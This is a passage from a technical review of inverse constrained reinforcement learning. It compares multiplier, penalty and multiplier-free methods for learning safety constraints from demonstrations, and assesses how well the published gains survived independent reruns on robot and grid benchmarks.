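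Smoothing also affects transfer, because it makes a constraint behave more like the penalty in the detour example from the survey by Liu and colleagues. Suppose the real wall is at x = −3, but a smoothed cost rises linearly from 0 at x = −2.5 to 1 at x = −3.5, with λ = 1. If being further left adds 0.5 to the reward per step, the agent can go as far as the wall before the penalty exceeds the extra reward. If a new task adds 0.9 instead, the agent can go to −3.4. Retraining λ on the new task might correct this, but a sharp boundary at −3 would have stopped the agent in both cases.

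## Can the multiplier be steadied or left out?

Researchers can damp the multiplier's oscillation by changing its update rule. They can also train a constraint network without a multiplier, as long as the network can output costs of any size. But removing the multiplier doesn't end the oscillation, because the size of the cost then determines how heavily the policy is penalized, as the multiplier did. An agent that uses the learned constraint in a new task will usually need a multiplier again.

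### Adding a proportional term

The ordinary rule adds a fraction of the current excess cost to λ at every update, so λ is a running total of past excesses. Engineers call this integral control. A heater controlled this way keeps increasing its output while the room is cold, so its output peaks just as the room reaches the right temperature. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same pattern in constrained reinforcement learning. In an oscillating run, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

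Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With e for the current excess cost J(π, c) − α, the multiplier becomes

λ = K_I · (sum of all e so far) + K_P · e + K_D · (latest change in e)

As before, λ cannot fall below zero. The proportional term K_P · e acts immediately and disappears as soon as the policy is back within budget.

In the one-decision problem with c = 1, a budget of 0.3 and step sizes of 0.1, p started at 0.5 and fell to about 0.1 on its first swing. With K_P = 2, the excess of 0.2 raises λ from 1 to 1.4 at once, so p starts to fall earlier and slows as it approaches 0.3. It overshoots once, to 0.27, and then settles.

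For small steps, the distance x between p and its correct value follows the equation of a pendulum with friction:

x″ + K_P c² x′ + c² x = 0

The middle term provides damping, which the ordinary rule lacks. K_P must be at least 2/c to prevent repeated swings, so this minimum doubles if the constraint network halves its cost during training. Stooke and colleagues also propose a way to make tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost, which could be useful in ICRL, where the scale of the cost keeps changing.

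In this problem, the derivative term on its own changes the equation to (1 + K_D c²) x″ + c² x = 0, which slows the oscillations without damping them. In problems with curved constraints, it can act before a violation occurs, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be unstable.

They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training under the ordinary rule. PID control damped the oscillation and greatly reduced constraint violations.

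Later, however, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both earned an average reward of 2.91. The average cost was lower with PID, at 13.7 against 16.7, but the 99th percentile of cost was higher, at 83 against 64. On a robot-arm task, none of the multiplier methods converged. Both multipliers were competitors to the paper's own method, but there was no obvious reason to favour the ordinary one over PID. A proportional term helps only if the multiplier is causing the instability. The cost function was fixed in both papers, so neither result shows how PID handles a changing constraint.

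### Optimistic updates

In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. Training looked stable when results were averaged over seeds, but in a single run the agent kept switching between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging learning curves can therefore hide oscillation that occurs in every run.

Their remedy replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the one-decision problem, with u = 1 − λc as the slope for the policy and e = cp − α as the excess cost, update k is

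p ← p + η(2u_k − u_{k−1})
λ ← λ + η(2e_k − e_{k−1})

The method is called optimistic because it assumes the latest change in the gradient will continue. With ηc = 0.1, the distance from the saddle point grew by 0.5% per step under ordinary simultaneous updates, but under optimistic updates it shrinks by 0.5% per step and halves in about 137 steps. Optimistic updates work in this example for any ηc below 0.5.

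The optimistic rule for λ is a form of proportional-integral control. It adds ηe_k, as the ordinary rule does, plus η(e_k − e_{k−1}), a proportional term with K_P = η. In the example, K_P is only 0.1, a twentieth of the value used above, so the damping is weak.

This explains why both updates have to be optimistic. Moskovitz and colleagues hoped to change only the multiplier and leave the reinforcement learning algorithm alone, but they prove that this fails on some problems. In the one-decision problem, an optimistic multiplier with an ordinary policy update turns the outward spiral into an almost closed loop. The proof does not rule out PID control, because a larger K_P makes the multiplier and policy settle even with an ordinary policy update.

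Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last policy converges, not just the average, when the algorithm works directly with visit frequencies and the cost is fixed. They report that the method also converged with neural networks and improved on strong baselines. But in ICRL, after the constraint network changes, the previous gradient still refers to the old cost, so the first optimistic step treats the jump in cost as a trend in the policy's behaviour.

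### A fixed penalty weight

Gaurav and colleagues replace the multiplier with a penalty method. Their policy training alternates between two steps, with θ for the policy's weights:

1. **Correction:** θ ← θ − η₁ ∇ max(0, J(π, c) − β), repeated for a few updates. This lowers the cost and does nothing if the policy is already within the budget β.
2. **Reward:** an ordinary PPO update that ignores the cost.

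Gaurav and colleagues keep the penalty out of the PPO update because its gradient would interfere with learning. Because the method keeps no running total, no accumulated penalty pushes the policy past its target. In the one-decision problem, p rises slightly above 0.3 in the reward step, and the correction brings it back. However, each round of the published algorithm ends with the reward step, so the policy it returns tends to be slightly over budget. They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee a policy within the budget, but report that the constraint approximately held.

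The constraint network has no separate correction step. Instead, it minimizes a single loss with a fixed weight w:

−J(πmix, c) + w · max(0, J(πE, c) − β)

They tried weights (w) of 1.5, 15 and 150, found 1.5 too low, and used 15. The grid example shows why a low weight fails. When the expert is over its limit, the cost of a cell falls only if the mixture of past policies visits it less than w times as often as the expert does. If the mixture visits a safe cell twice as often as the expert, the cell's cost keeps rising at w = 1.5 but falls at w = 15.

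On the four grid and cart-and-pole tasks, where neither step used a multiplier, the average constraint error ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the 2021 method. The two methods also differ in their use of past policies, so the penalty method does not account for the whole gap.

There is less evidence for the policy step. Plots from a single seed show high reward and falling violations while the expert trained on the true constraint. For the robots and a lane-change task, Gaurav and colleagues saved time by switching to a highly optimized implementation of PPO-Lagrange, which uses a multiplier. They were therefore still using a multiplier in policy training when they obtained their constraint error of 0.05 on HalfCheetah.

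### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

A policy responds only to the product λc, so a network that can output any multiple of its cost does not need a separate λ. Hugessen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For any cost c, let V(c) be the expert's lead over the best competing policy:

V(c) = min over π: J(πE, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

The three-level game maximizes V(λc) over both c and λ. The simplified game maximizes V(c) over c alone. Suppose that whenever a cost is admissible, all its positive multiples are too. The two games then have the same maximum:

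- Setting λ = 1 turns the three-level game into the simplified one, so the three-level maximum is at least as high.
- Every λc is itself an admissible cost, so the simplified game can reach every value that the three-level game can. Its maximum is therefore at least as high.

A set with this property is called a cone. The theorem assumes a convex cone, but the argument above never uses convexity, so it also applies to neural networks. If the output layer is linear, multiplying its weights and bias by λ multiplies the cost by λ. A leaky ReLU on the output preserves this property.

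A sigmoid output breaks this condition because it stays below 1, so a cost of 0.8 cannot double to 1.6. Suppose a forbidden step gives 2 more reward than an allowed one. No sigmoid cost can deter the agent without a multiplier, but a cost of 0.9 with λ = 2.5 gives a penalty of 2.25, which is enough. In the HalfCheetah example, the forbidden step gave only 0.4 more reward, so a sigmoid cost would have been enough without a multiplier. Whether breaking the condition matters therefore depends on the size of the rewards. Clipping the output at 20 also breaks it, but causes trouble only if a forbidden step gives over 20 more reward than the alternative.

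A penalty on the size of the cost, like the L2 penalty in the same paper, also breaks the equivalence. With a multiplier, the cost could shrink to a tenth while λ rises tenfold, which would keep the same effect on the policy but reduce the penalty to a hundredth. Without a multiplier, shrinking the cost to reduce the penalty also weakens its effect on the policy.

The theorem's second part states that, under stronger assumptions, ICRL is a case of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The policies must form a compact set that includes the expert's policy. Rewards and costs must come from the same vector space, in which every function is a weighted sum of fixed features whose values lie between 0 and 1. A vector space includes the negative of each of its members, so a "cost" may also be a bonus.

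These assumptions make the result weaker than it sounds. Since c = r is an allowed cost, both problems have an optimal value of zero whatever the true constraint is. Once the policy matches the expert, the inverse reinforcement learning objective is also zero for every cost, including c = 0, which forbids nothing. So besides reaching this value, the learned cost must give the policy no reason to depart from the expert's behaviour.

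The oscillation also persists without the multiplier. Suppose the expert takes the risky action 30% of the time and the network learns its cost c directly. The policy's probability p of taking that action changes in proportion to 1 − c, and the cost changes in proportion to p − 0.3. The policy and multiplier follow the same equations when c = 1, so simultaneous updates spiral outward in the same way. The simplified method has one fewer quantity to tune, but it still needs something to damp the policy and the cost, such as the L2 penalty on the expert's states.

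The simplification also works better for hard constraints than for soft ones. Hugessen and colleagues write that with the optimal λ, maximizing r − λc solves the constrained problem exactly. Moskovitz and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "the scalarization fallacy". In the one-decision problem at λ = 1, every p has the same value, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.3. Unconstrained problems always have an optimal policy that isn't random, but a constrained problem may require a random one. The exception is a budget close to the highest or lowest possible cost. The robot benchmark's walls have a budget of zero, so a large enough penalty is enough there.

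### The number of samples

Yue and colleagues compare the two approaches in theory. They call the simplified method inverse reward correction, because it adds a learned term to the reward instead of learning a separate constraint. For S states, A actions, rewards up to R and accuracy ε, their upper bounds on the number of samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are:

Reward correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

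ICRL: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

Ignoring the difference between σ² and 4R², the bound for ICRL is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 11 at 0.7, the value in the grid experiments.

The number σ can widen the gap further. With C for the largest cost and d for the smallest nonzero difference in long-run reward between an action and the expert's policy,

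σ = √3 · γC · (R(3 + γ)/d + 1 − γ)

With R = C = 1, d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the ICRL bound is about 12 million times the bound for reward correction. It is larger because ICRL has to decide whether each action would have earned more than the expert's choice. If so, the action must be forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. When the difference in reward is small, the learner needs many samples to tell which action would have earned more.

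These are upper bounds, so they do not show that ICRL needs so many more samples, and part of the gap may come from the proof. The accuracy ε also refers to an error in the reward correction in one bound and an error in the cost in the other, and errors of the same size may not be equally harmful. Both bounds assume finitely many states and a learner that can query any state-action pair for the next state and the expert's action. Neither assumption holds for the robot tasks, where the learner has only recordings of the expert.

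### Taking the constraint to a new task

Yue and colleagues' main objection is that, as in the survey's detour example, the penalty imposed by a reward correction may explain the expert's choice on one task but be too small on another. They work through a grid with a discount factor of 0.7, a goal worth 10 and a correction of −3 for entering a forbidden square. At the square where the agent must choose a route, the forbidden route is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. In the new task, the goal is worth 20 and movement is partly random in four squares. The forbidden route is then worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent breaks the constraint.

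This failure can also happen without the random movement. If only the goal's reward doubles, the detour is worth 4.8, still less than the 6.8 for the route through the forbidden square. An increase of just over 20% is enough, because the correction of −3 is about 20% larger than the smallest one that works in the original task, about −2.5. A correction of −10 would explain the same demonstrations and would fail only if the reward quadrupled. Alternating training may tend to produce small margins, because the policy stops visiting the forbidden square once the penalty slightly exceeds the gain, and nothing then increases the cost.

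Their experiments agree with this analysis:

- **Four 7 × 7 grids, hard constraints.** The goal's reward rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. Reward correction learned faster on the original tasks but produced unsafe policies on the new ones. With ICRL, costs fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. Each result averages three seeds.
- **One grid, soft constraint.** Only the goal's reward changed. Reward correction remained safe at 1.2 and 1.4 times the original reward, but not at 1.6 times or more. ICRL remained safe up to 2 times, the highest value tested.
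- **HalfCheetah.** The new task had 10% higher rewards and noisy observations. Reward correction again reached zero violations sooner on the original task but failed to keep the robot safe on the new one, where ICRL did better. There were three seeds, and the reward-correction method was the version of Hugessen and colleagues with clipping, not their improved one.

But Yue and colleagues test the learned correction as a fixed part of the new task's reward, whereas Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned function as a constraint and training a new multiplier for it. In the grid with the doubled reward, any λ above about 1.7 makes the detour better again. At λ = 2, the forbidden route is worth 9.8 − 6 = 3.8 and the detour 4.8. The failure therefore comes from omitting the multiplier on the new task rather than during learning. A direct test would use the same learned cost on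 a new task with and without a new multiplier.

The cost must behave like a constraint to be reused this way. A leaky ReLU allows slightly negative costs. With a cost of −0.1 on safe steps, an agent could offset a forbidden step that costs 3 by taking 30 safe ones. Setting negative costs to zero before the transfer would prevent this. When the budget is zero, small positive costs on safe steps make λ rise without limit.

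The guarantee for ICRL is also limited to actions that break the constraint and earn more than the expert's behaviour in both tasks. If a forbidden action was unrewarding in the original task, nothing in training led the learner to give it a cost, and the new task may reward it.

Soft constraints can fail in a new task even if the reward stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, the true cost of a square is 1, the learned cost is 0.85 and the budget is 0.8, leaving aside a discount factor that applies equally to all three. Both costs rule out a direct path through the square. In the new task, the agent enters the square only 90% of the time when it tries to. The learned cost of the path drops to 0.765, which is within the budget, but its true cost is 0.9, which still exceeds the budget.

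### SafeQIL

SafeQIL, the 2026 method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, has neither a multiplier nor an explicit constraint. It trains a discriminator to estimate φ, the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations, and uses φ to blend the task reward r with a safety penalty:

R = φ · r + (1 − φ) · log φ

For a task reward of 1, the combined reward is 0.89 in a state with φ = 0.9, 0.15 at φ = 0.5, and −1.97 at φ = 0.1. At φ = 0.1, a step is still worth taking if its task reward is above about 21. No rule increases the penalty when the agent keeps breaking the constraint. The penalty grows only if the discriminator lowers φ further, so the discriminator partly replaces the multiplier.

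SafeQIL also limits how promising an unfamiliar state can look. For each state in the agent's data, it finds a similar state in the demonstrations and estimates the long-run value of the expert's action there. If the agent's estimate for its own state is higher, training pushes it down, with a strength proportional to 1 − φ. (The published formula selects the demonstration state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so this is presumably a misprint.)

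The policy and the discriminator still train against each other, so a cycle remains possible. As the agent's behaviour approaches the expert's, φ approaches 0.5 even in safe states, which removes half of the task reward and adds a small penalty. The discriminator has a gradient penalty, but it pulls the slope toward 1, and training with that kind of penalty did not converge in the two-parameter GAN example.

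Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with VICRL, which learns an explicit constraint and trains its policy with a multiplier. The table gives the average cost and reward per episode over three seeds. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on every task.

| Task | SafeQIL: cost | SafeQIL: reward | VICRL: cost | VICRL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 34 ± 3 | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 63 ± 11 | 21.9 ± 1.2 |
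| Circling | 29 ± 8 | 27.1 ± 4.1 | 5 ± 1 | 26.3 ± 0.7 |
| Pressing buttons | 70 ± 73 | −3.8 ± 3.1 | 35 ± 23 | −14.1 ± 10.8 |
| Pushing a box | 57 ± 30 | −0.6 ± 0.7 | 56 ± 71 | −9.1 ± 8.6 |

Leaving out the multiplier did not consistently make the agent safer. SafeQIL had a clearly lower cost on the goal task, but VICRL had a clearly lower cost on the circling task with about the same reward. On the other two tasks, the costs varied too much to rank the two methods, and both methods had negative average rewards.

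An ablation on the goal task removed the limit on the value of unfamiliar states. The average cost fell slightly, from 34 to 29, but its standard deviation across seeds rose from 3 to 14. The limit may therefore make training more consistent. With only three seeds per version, though, a difference in spread this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the results are normally distributed.

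## How much of the published gains survives reimplementation?

The 2021 method mostly did worse when other researchers ran it than in the original paper. VICRL, the variational method introduced with the benchmark, kept its safety advantage over the 2021 method in one independent test. Most of the other gains described so far appear to have no published retest.

### Rerunning, porting and rebuilding

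Rerunning a method's original code on new tasks or with new settings shows how much the published results depended on the original tasks or settings. Porting the method to another reinforcement learning algorithm shows whether the constraint learning works without its original policy training, and rebuilding it from the paper shows whether the published description is complete.

None of the studies below rebuilt the 2021 method from the paper alone. Anyone who tried would find that the paper gives a faulty bound for early stopping and lists a budget of zero, which no policy can meet.

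Anwar and colleagues originally claimed that their method reached the expert's reward on HalfCheetah and Ant. GAIL-constraint also reached it, so their method showed an advantage only when they transferred the constraints to other robots. They measured reward in a simulator that ends the episode at the first constraint violation, so their measure is essentially the benchmark's feasible reward.

Four later sets of experiments used the 2021 method as a baseline. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, compared it with a new method called CA-ICRL.

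| Study | What the researchers ran | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | The original code | Expert-level reward on HalfCheetah and Ant |
| Gaurav and colleagues | An adaptation of the original code, with new settings and the wall at x = −1 | Constraint error of 0.35 ± 0.17 on HalfCheetah and 0.41 ± 0.00 on Ant |
| Liu and colleagues | MECL, with the wall at x = −3 | Violations in 40% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 0% on Ant |
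| Hugessen and colleagues | MECL, with the benchmark's code and settings | Less reward and more violations than their full method without a multiplier, over five tasks |
| Hugessen and colleagues | A port to SAC, with six combinations of learning rates | No combination worked consistently |
| Subramanian and colleagues | The 2021 method, on noisier versions of the benchmark's tasks | Less reward and more violations than CA-ICRL |

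Only the experiments by Hugessen and colleagues are independent of the benchmark team. The paper by Gaurav and colleagues shares all four of its authors with the benchmark, and the CA-ICRL paper shares three of its five.

Gaurav and colleagues write that the method "completely fails to recover a reasonable constraint" on Ant, but MECL had no violations there in the benchmark. These results can both be true because a policy can avoid violations without a good constraint. Ant earns reward for moving away from its starting point in any direction, so a policy that happens to go forward is safe even if the learned constraint is useless.

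The error of 0.41 also suggests that the network collapsed to allowing everything, which would give an error of 0.40 or 0.41, depending on whether the position at the wall counts as forbidden. Because the results show no visible spread across five seeds, this probably happened in every run.

### How much the settings changed

Moving the wall from x = −3 to x = −1 made the task harder, but it can't fully explain the weaker results. The benchmark kept the wall at x = −3, and MECL still violated the constraint in 40% of episodes on HalfCheetah.

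The settings are a more likely cause of the failure on Ant. Gaurav and colleagues used the same learning rates for the baselines as for their own method, to make the comparison fair. For the 2021 method, this meant large changes:

| Setting on Ant | Original paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| Constraint network learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Constraint steps per round | Up to 10 | Up to 5 |
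| Multiplier step size | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The policy's learning rate was almost 17 times its original value, and the multiplier's step size was a hundredth of its original value. With an excess cost of 1 per update, the multiplier would need 90 updates instead of one to rise from 0.1 to 1.

The high policy learning rate could also explain the collapse. If it kept the robot from learning to walk, the robot would have stayed near its starting point and never reached the forbidden region. Nothing in training would then have pushed the constraint network to forbid that region, and the regularizer would have pushed its scores toward "allowed". Rerunning Ant with the original settings and the new wall would test this.

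The two cart-and-pole tasks were also a poor fit for the 2021 method because the cart can start in the forbidden region, so even the expert's recordings can contain forbidden states. Gaurav and colleagues allowed for this in their own method with budgets of 50 and 30, but ran the 2021 method with a budget of 0. The 2021 method had constraint errors of 0.21 and 0.27 on these tasks, compared with 0.02 and 0.08 for their method.

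They also tuned their own method more than the 2021 method. They chose its budget from two values on the cart-and-pole and robot tasks, and its penalty weight from three, while the 2021 method had the same multiplier settings on every task.

GAIL-constraint had lower constraint errors (0.20 on HalfCheetah and 0.17 on Ant) than the 2021 method, but longer training may have helped it. It trained for 3.5 million simulator steps, while the 2021 method trained for 1.25 million according to the listed settings, or 2 million according to the text.

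The rerun is therefore good evidence that the 2021 method needs careful tuning, but weak evidence that it cannot learn these constraints.

### What the benchmark changed

Liu and colleagues took the learning rates for their robot tasks from the 2021 paper and its code, so MECL is closer to the original in that respect. But their networks all have three hidden layers of 64 units, whereas the original constraint network for HalfCheetah had one layer of 20. They also recorded new expert demonstrations and added three robot tasks.

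The table shows the violation rates:

| Task | GAIL-constraint | Binary classifier | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |

MECL's two worst results come from the pendulum and Swimmer, which were not in the 2021 paper, so some of the apparent decline is due to harder or less suitable tasks. The benchmark also measures violations more strictly, counting whole episodes where the 2021 paper counted individual time steps.

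GAIL-constraint still performed about as well as MECL, the 2021 method, on the original two robots. On HalfCheetah, it had no violations and earned slightly more reward than MECL. On Ant, neither method had violations, and MECL earned more reward, by about 1.9 standard errors.

The binary classifier did much worse than the other two methods in the original 2021 results. That did not hold on Ant in the benchmark, where the classifier collected an average reward of 11,956 without any violations, compared with 8,546 for MECL. The gap is about 3.2 standard errors, so seed variation is unlikely to explain it.

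Later comparisons mostly missed this reversal. Gaurav and colleagues left the classifier out because it had done worse in the 2021 paper. Hugessen and colleagues also left out a method that earlier work had found weaker, evidently the classifier. Subramanian and colleagues included it, but only on the highway task and on noisier versions of the robot tasks.

### MECL against plain inverse reinforcement learning

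The most informative rerun is the comparison by Hugessen and colleagues. They ran MECL and GAIL-constraint with the benchmark's code and settings, and trained their own versions of inverse reinforcement learning for 5 million steps. They ran each method with five seeds on each of the five robot tasks.

They averaged the last 50 test episodes of each run. Their own program runs five test episodes after every 5,000 training steps, so these 50 episodes cover ten successive versions of the policy. Averaging across them makes the score less dependent on when training stops, but it can hide oscillation over the final 50,000 steps.

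They divided rewards by the expert's reward and pooled the five tasks. They then compared the mean, the median, the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which measures how far runs fall short of the expert's level.

Even their simplest version, which clips the learned cost and uses one critic and no multiplier, had significantly fewer violations than MECL on three of the four statistics. Its reward was also generally higher, though not always significantly. It generally had fewer violations than GAIL-constraint, with no significant difference in reward.

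The full version, with the L2 penalty, separate critics and resets, also clearly outperformed MECL. It beat GAIL-constraint significantly on almost every statistic except the median. The benchmark had not shown that a multiplier was necessary, and this comparison is fairly strong evidence that it isn't, at least on these tasks.

MECL trains its policy with PPO and the new method uses SAC, so the comparison doesn't show that removing the multiplier caused the improvement. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not claim that their approach is better in all cases. Testing their method with PPO would have separated the two effects.

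Tuning probably matters less here than it did for Ant. MECL used the settings its developers had published for these tasks. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the constraint network's learning rate, choosing between two values for each task. If both values were equally good and they picked the better result from the same five seeds they reported, the expected gain would be about 0.56 standard errors. That is too small to explain a large lead, but it could change the outcome of a close comparison.

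### Demonstrations that break the constraint

The benchmark also included expert demonstrations that violated the constraints. Liu and colleagues added random actions while recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained violations. On HalfCheetah, GAIL-constraint and the binary classifier were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust method, although its performance dropped markedly at 80%.

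This could have been an argument for keeping the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues therefore ran their full method, MECL and GAIL-constraint on the same HalfCheetah datasets:

| Trajectories with violations | Full method against MECL: reward | Full method and MECL: violations | GAIL-constraint: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Significantly higher | Both near zero | None |
| 50% | Higher, not significantly | Both near zero | None |
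| 80% | Higher, not significantly | Both near zero | None |

When reimplemented, GAIL-constraint was still weak and MECL was still robust. But a method without a multiplier was at least as robust as MECL, so the multiplier does not explain MECL's advantage over GAIL-constraint.

MECL's near-zero violation rates are surprising because, in the benchmark, it violated the constraint in 40% of HalfCheetah episodes with clean demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which can exclude one failed run out of five, but two complete failures would still produce a violation rate of 33%.

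If 40% of MECL runs fail completely, the chance of at most one failure in five runs is 34%, and the chance of this happening at all three levels is about 4%. The benchmark may have had an unlucky set of seeds on HalfCheetah, or the difference may come from something else, such as training length or the demonstrations.

### The port to SAC

Hugessen and colleagues also tried to reproduce the benchmark's results with SAC in place of PPO. If SAC alone explained their method's lead, the 2021 method should have improved with SAC too. They tested two learning rates for the constraint network (0.0001 and 0.001) and three for the multiplier (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01). They ran each of the six combinations for 3 million steps on all five robot tasks.

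None of the combinations worked consistently, and Hugessen and colleagues report considerable difficulty reproducing the benchmark's performance. Their curves suggest that the port was unreliable but sometimes worked. The reward axes extend to about 10,000 on HalfCheetah, 15,000 on Ant and 1,200 on Walker, while MECL averaged 3,025, 8,546 and 127 in the benchmark. At least one combination therefore probably did well on each of these tasks for part of the run, though error bands may account for some of that range.

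The port also left out much of the original training schedule. It took only one constraint step per round, so importance weights and early stopping had no effect. The highest constraint learning rate it tried was 0.001, a tenth of the original. The highest multiplier learning rate was a tenth of the original for HalfCheetah and a hundredth for Ant. Learning rates do not carry over directly between PPO and SAC, but the search was narrow.

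The failed port is some evidence that switching to SAC alone does not improve the 2021 method. The two may still be compatible, because a wider search or a schedule closer to the original might have worked.

### Help from behaviour cloning

Kim and colleagues reported good results with a multiplier, but the port by Hugessen and colleagues struggled. The difference may be due to extra components that Hugessen and colleagues found in the earlier code and did not use in their port. These include behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. Hugessen and colleagues also describe the earlier code as a SAC implementation, although Kim and colleagues name PPO as their policy optimizer.

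Kim and colleagues clone the expert at the start of every round to reduce the simulation needed, then train the policy against the current constraint using a PID multiplier. These additions make it harder to credit their results to constraint learning, because a cloned policy can match the expert's reward and safety even if the learned constraint is wrong.

Their maze experiment shows this problem. An ant robot has to reach ten different goals in a maze whose walls it can pass through at a cost of 1 per step. The learner has expert demonstrations for all ten tasks and must infer the shared walls. After one round, the policies matched the expert's reward and violations on all tasks. The learned map took further rounds to approach the true maze, so cloning may account for much of the early success.

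Cloning cannot explain all of the results. On the simpler position and speed tasks, the policies' violations approached the expert's only over several rounds, as the learned constraint improved. Cloning also doesn't directly train the constraint network, which recovered both limits almost exactly. But Kim and colleagues do not report a version without cloning or one with an ordinary multiplier, so how much cloning and their multiplier each contributed is unknown.

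### VICRL

In the benchmark, VICRL violated the constraint less often than MECL on every robot task except Ant, where VICRL's rate was 2% and MECL's was 0%. VICRL also had the highest average reward on HalfCheetah, Ant and the pendulum. GAIL-constraint did better on Swimmer, and MECL collected more reward on Walker.

For each state and action, VICRL's network represents its uncertainty as a beta distribution over possible "allowed" scores. Parameters of 9 and 1 give an average of 0.9, while 90 and 10 give the same average but a much narrower spread, as if the network had more evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's results to the policy having to satisfy all the constraints drawn from this distribution, which makes it more cautious.

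The evidence for better driving is weaker. On the speed task, VICRL had violations in 24% of episodes and MECL in 31%. On the distance task, the rates were 31% and 41%. The comparison used only three seeds, and the rewards varied too much to rank the two methods.

Subramanian and colleagues retested VICRL on all five robot tasks and both driving tasks. Hugessen and colleagues left it out because they were not studying Bayesian methods. CA-ICRL, the method Subramanian and colleagues propose, also learns a beta distribution, but it scores a trajectory by a low percentile of that distribution. At 90% confidence this is the 10th percentile, which rises from 0.77 for parameters of 9 and 1 to 0.86 for 90 and 10, so more evidence makes the constraint less strict.

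CA-ICRL had fewer violations and more reward than VICRL and the other baselines. The robot tasks had changed, however, so this result does not show that VICRL's original gains disappeared. Subramanian and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robots' movements. In the benchmark, the constraint-learning methods generally tolerated noise only up to about 0.1, so they were already likely to perform poorly under the conditions of the later tests.

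The noise may have made the pendulum task almost impossible. If it affects the cart's position directly, the noise's standard deviation is 40 times the width of the strip where the agent can safely earn the full reward, and a cart at x = 0 has a 47% chance of crossing the limit in the next step. The pendulum task was the only robot task on which CA-ICRL's violation rate did not fall below 30%.

The number of training runs is also unclear. Subramanian and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times, which would be unusually many if each repeat used a different seed. But in the benchmark, "runs" are test episodes, and if the 50 repeats are too, the reported significance tests do not measure variation between seeds.

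The best independent support for VICRL comes from the SafeQIL experiments by Papadopoulos and Vouros in 2026. On their circling task, VICRL had an average cost of 5 ± 1, compared with 178 ± 7 for the 2021 method under one of its two settings. Each was run with three seeds, and the gap is far too large for seed variation to explain. VICRL also had a lower cost on the button task, 35 ± 23 compared with 222 ± 174, but that difference is less certain.

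VICRL therefore remained safer than the 2021 method on at least one new task. The evidence for a more general lead is weaker, because SafeQIL had a clearly lower cost on the goal task.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Readers cannot combine the scores from these studies into one ranking. On Walker, the benchmark's average rewards range from 28 to 127. Subramanian and colleagues later tested how many demonstrations CA-ICRL needs to reach rewards of 1,000 to 2,000 on a task with the same name. The lowest of these targets is almost eight times the benchmark's best average.

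CA-ICRL may be better than the earlier methods, but the SAC port of the 2021 method also seems to have reached about 1,200 on Walker at some point. Better policy training could therefore account for much of the increase. The tasks and reward calculations may also differ despite the shared name.

Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems, and in several of them MECL performs poorly on new tasks, including Peng and Billard's speed-limit experiment and the Point-Obstacle task. But MECL was a baseline for a new method in both, so the researchers had little reason to tune it as carefully as their own method.

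### Gains without a retest

Gaurav and colleagues reported learning accurate constraints, but this result appears to be untested outside their paper. Hugessen and colleagues did not include the method as a baseline. Neither did Subramanian and colleagues in the CA-ICRL paper, even though three of them had helped develop it. Both groups also evaluated methods by reward and violations, so their results do not show whether the learned constraints are accurate.

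The 2021 paper's transfer to a different robot has only indirect support, because Yue and colleagues' 2025 transfer tests changed the reward and the noise but not the robot. Those tests also left out Hugessen and colleagues' improved version of the method.

Two separate ablations support replaying past policies, one by Gaurav and colleagues and one in the paper on the positive-unlabeled method. But they tested different forms of replay, and neither group retested the other's. Nobody has directly retested the almost exact position and speed limits that Kim and colleagues recovered, either.

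Many of these tests would be practical to run, because code is available for the 2021 method, the benchmark, the simplified method, CA-ICRL and the work of Kim and colleagues. A particularly useful experiment would run the 2021 method and plain inverse reinforcement learning with both PPO and SAC, tuning each combination equally. It would show how much of the reported improvement comes from removing the multiplier and how much from better policy training. With 20 seeds per combination on each of HalfCheetah and Ant, the experiment would take 160 runs, or 320 to 640 machine-hours before tuning at the benchmark's two to four hours per run, although SAC may take longer.
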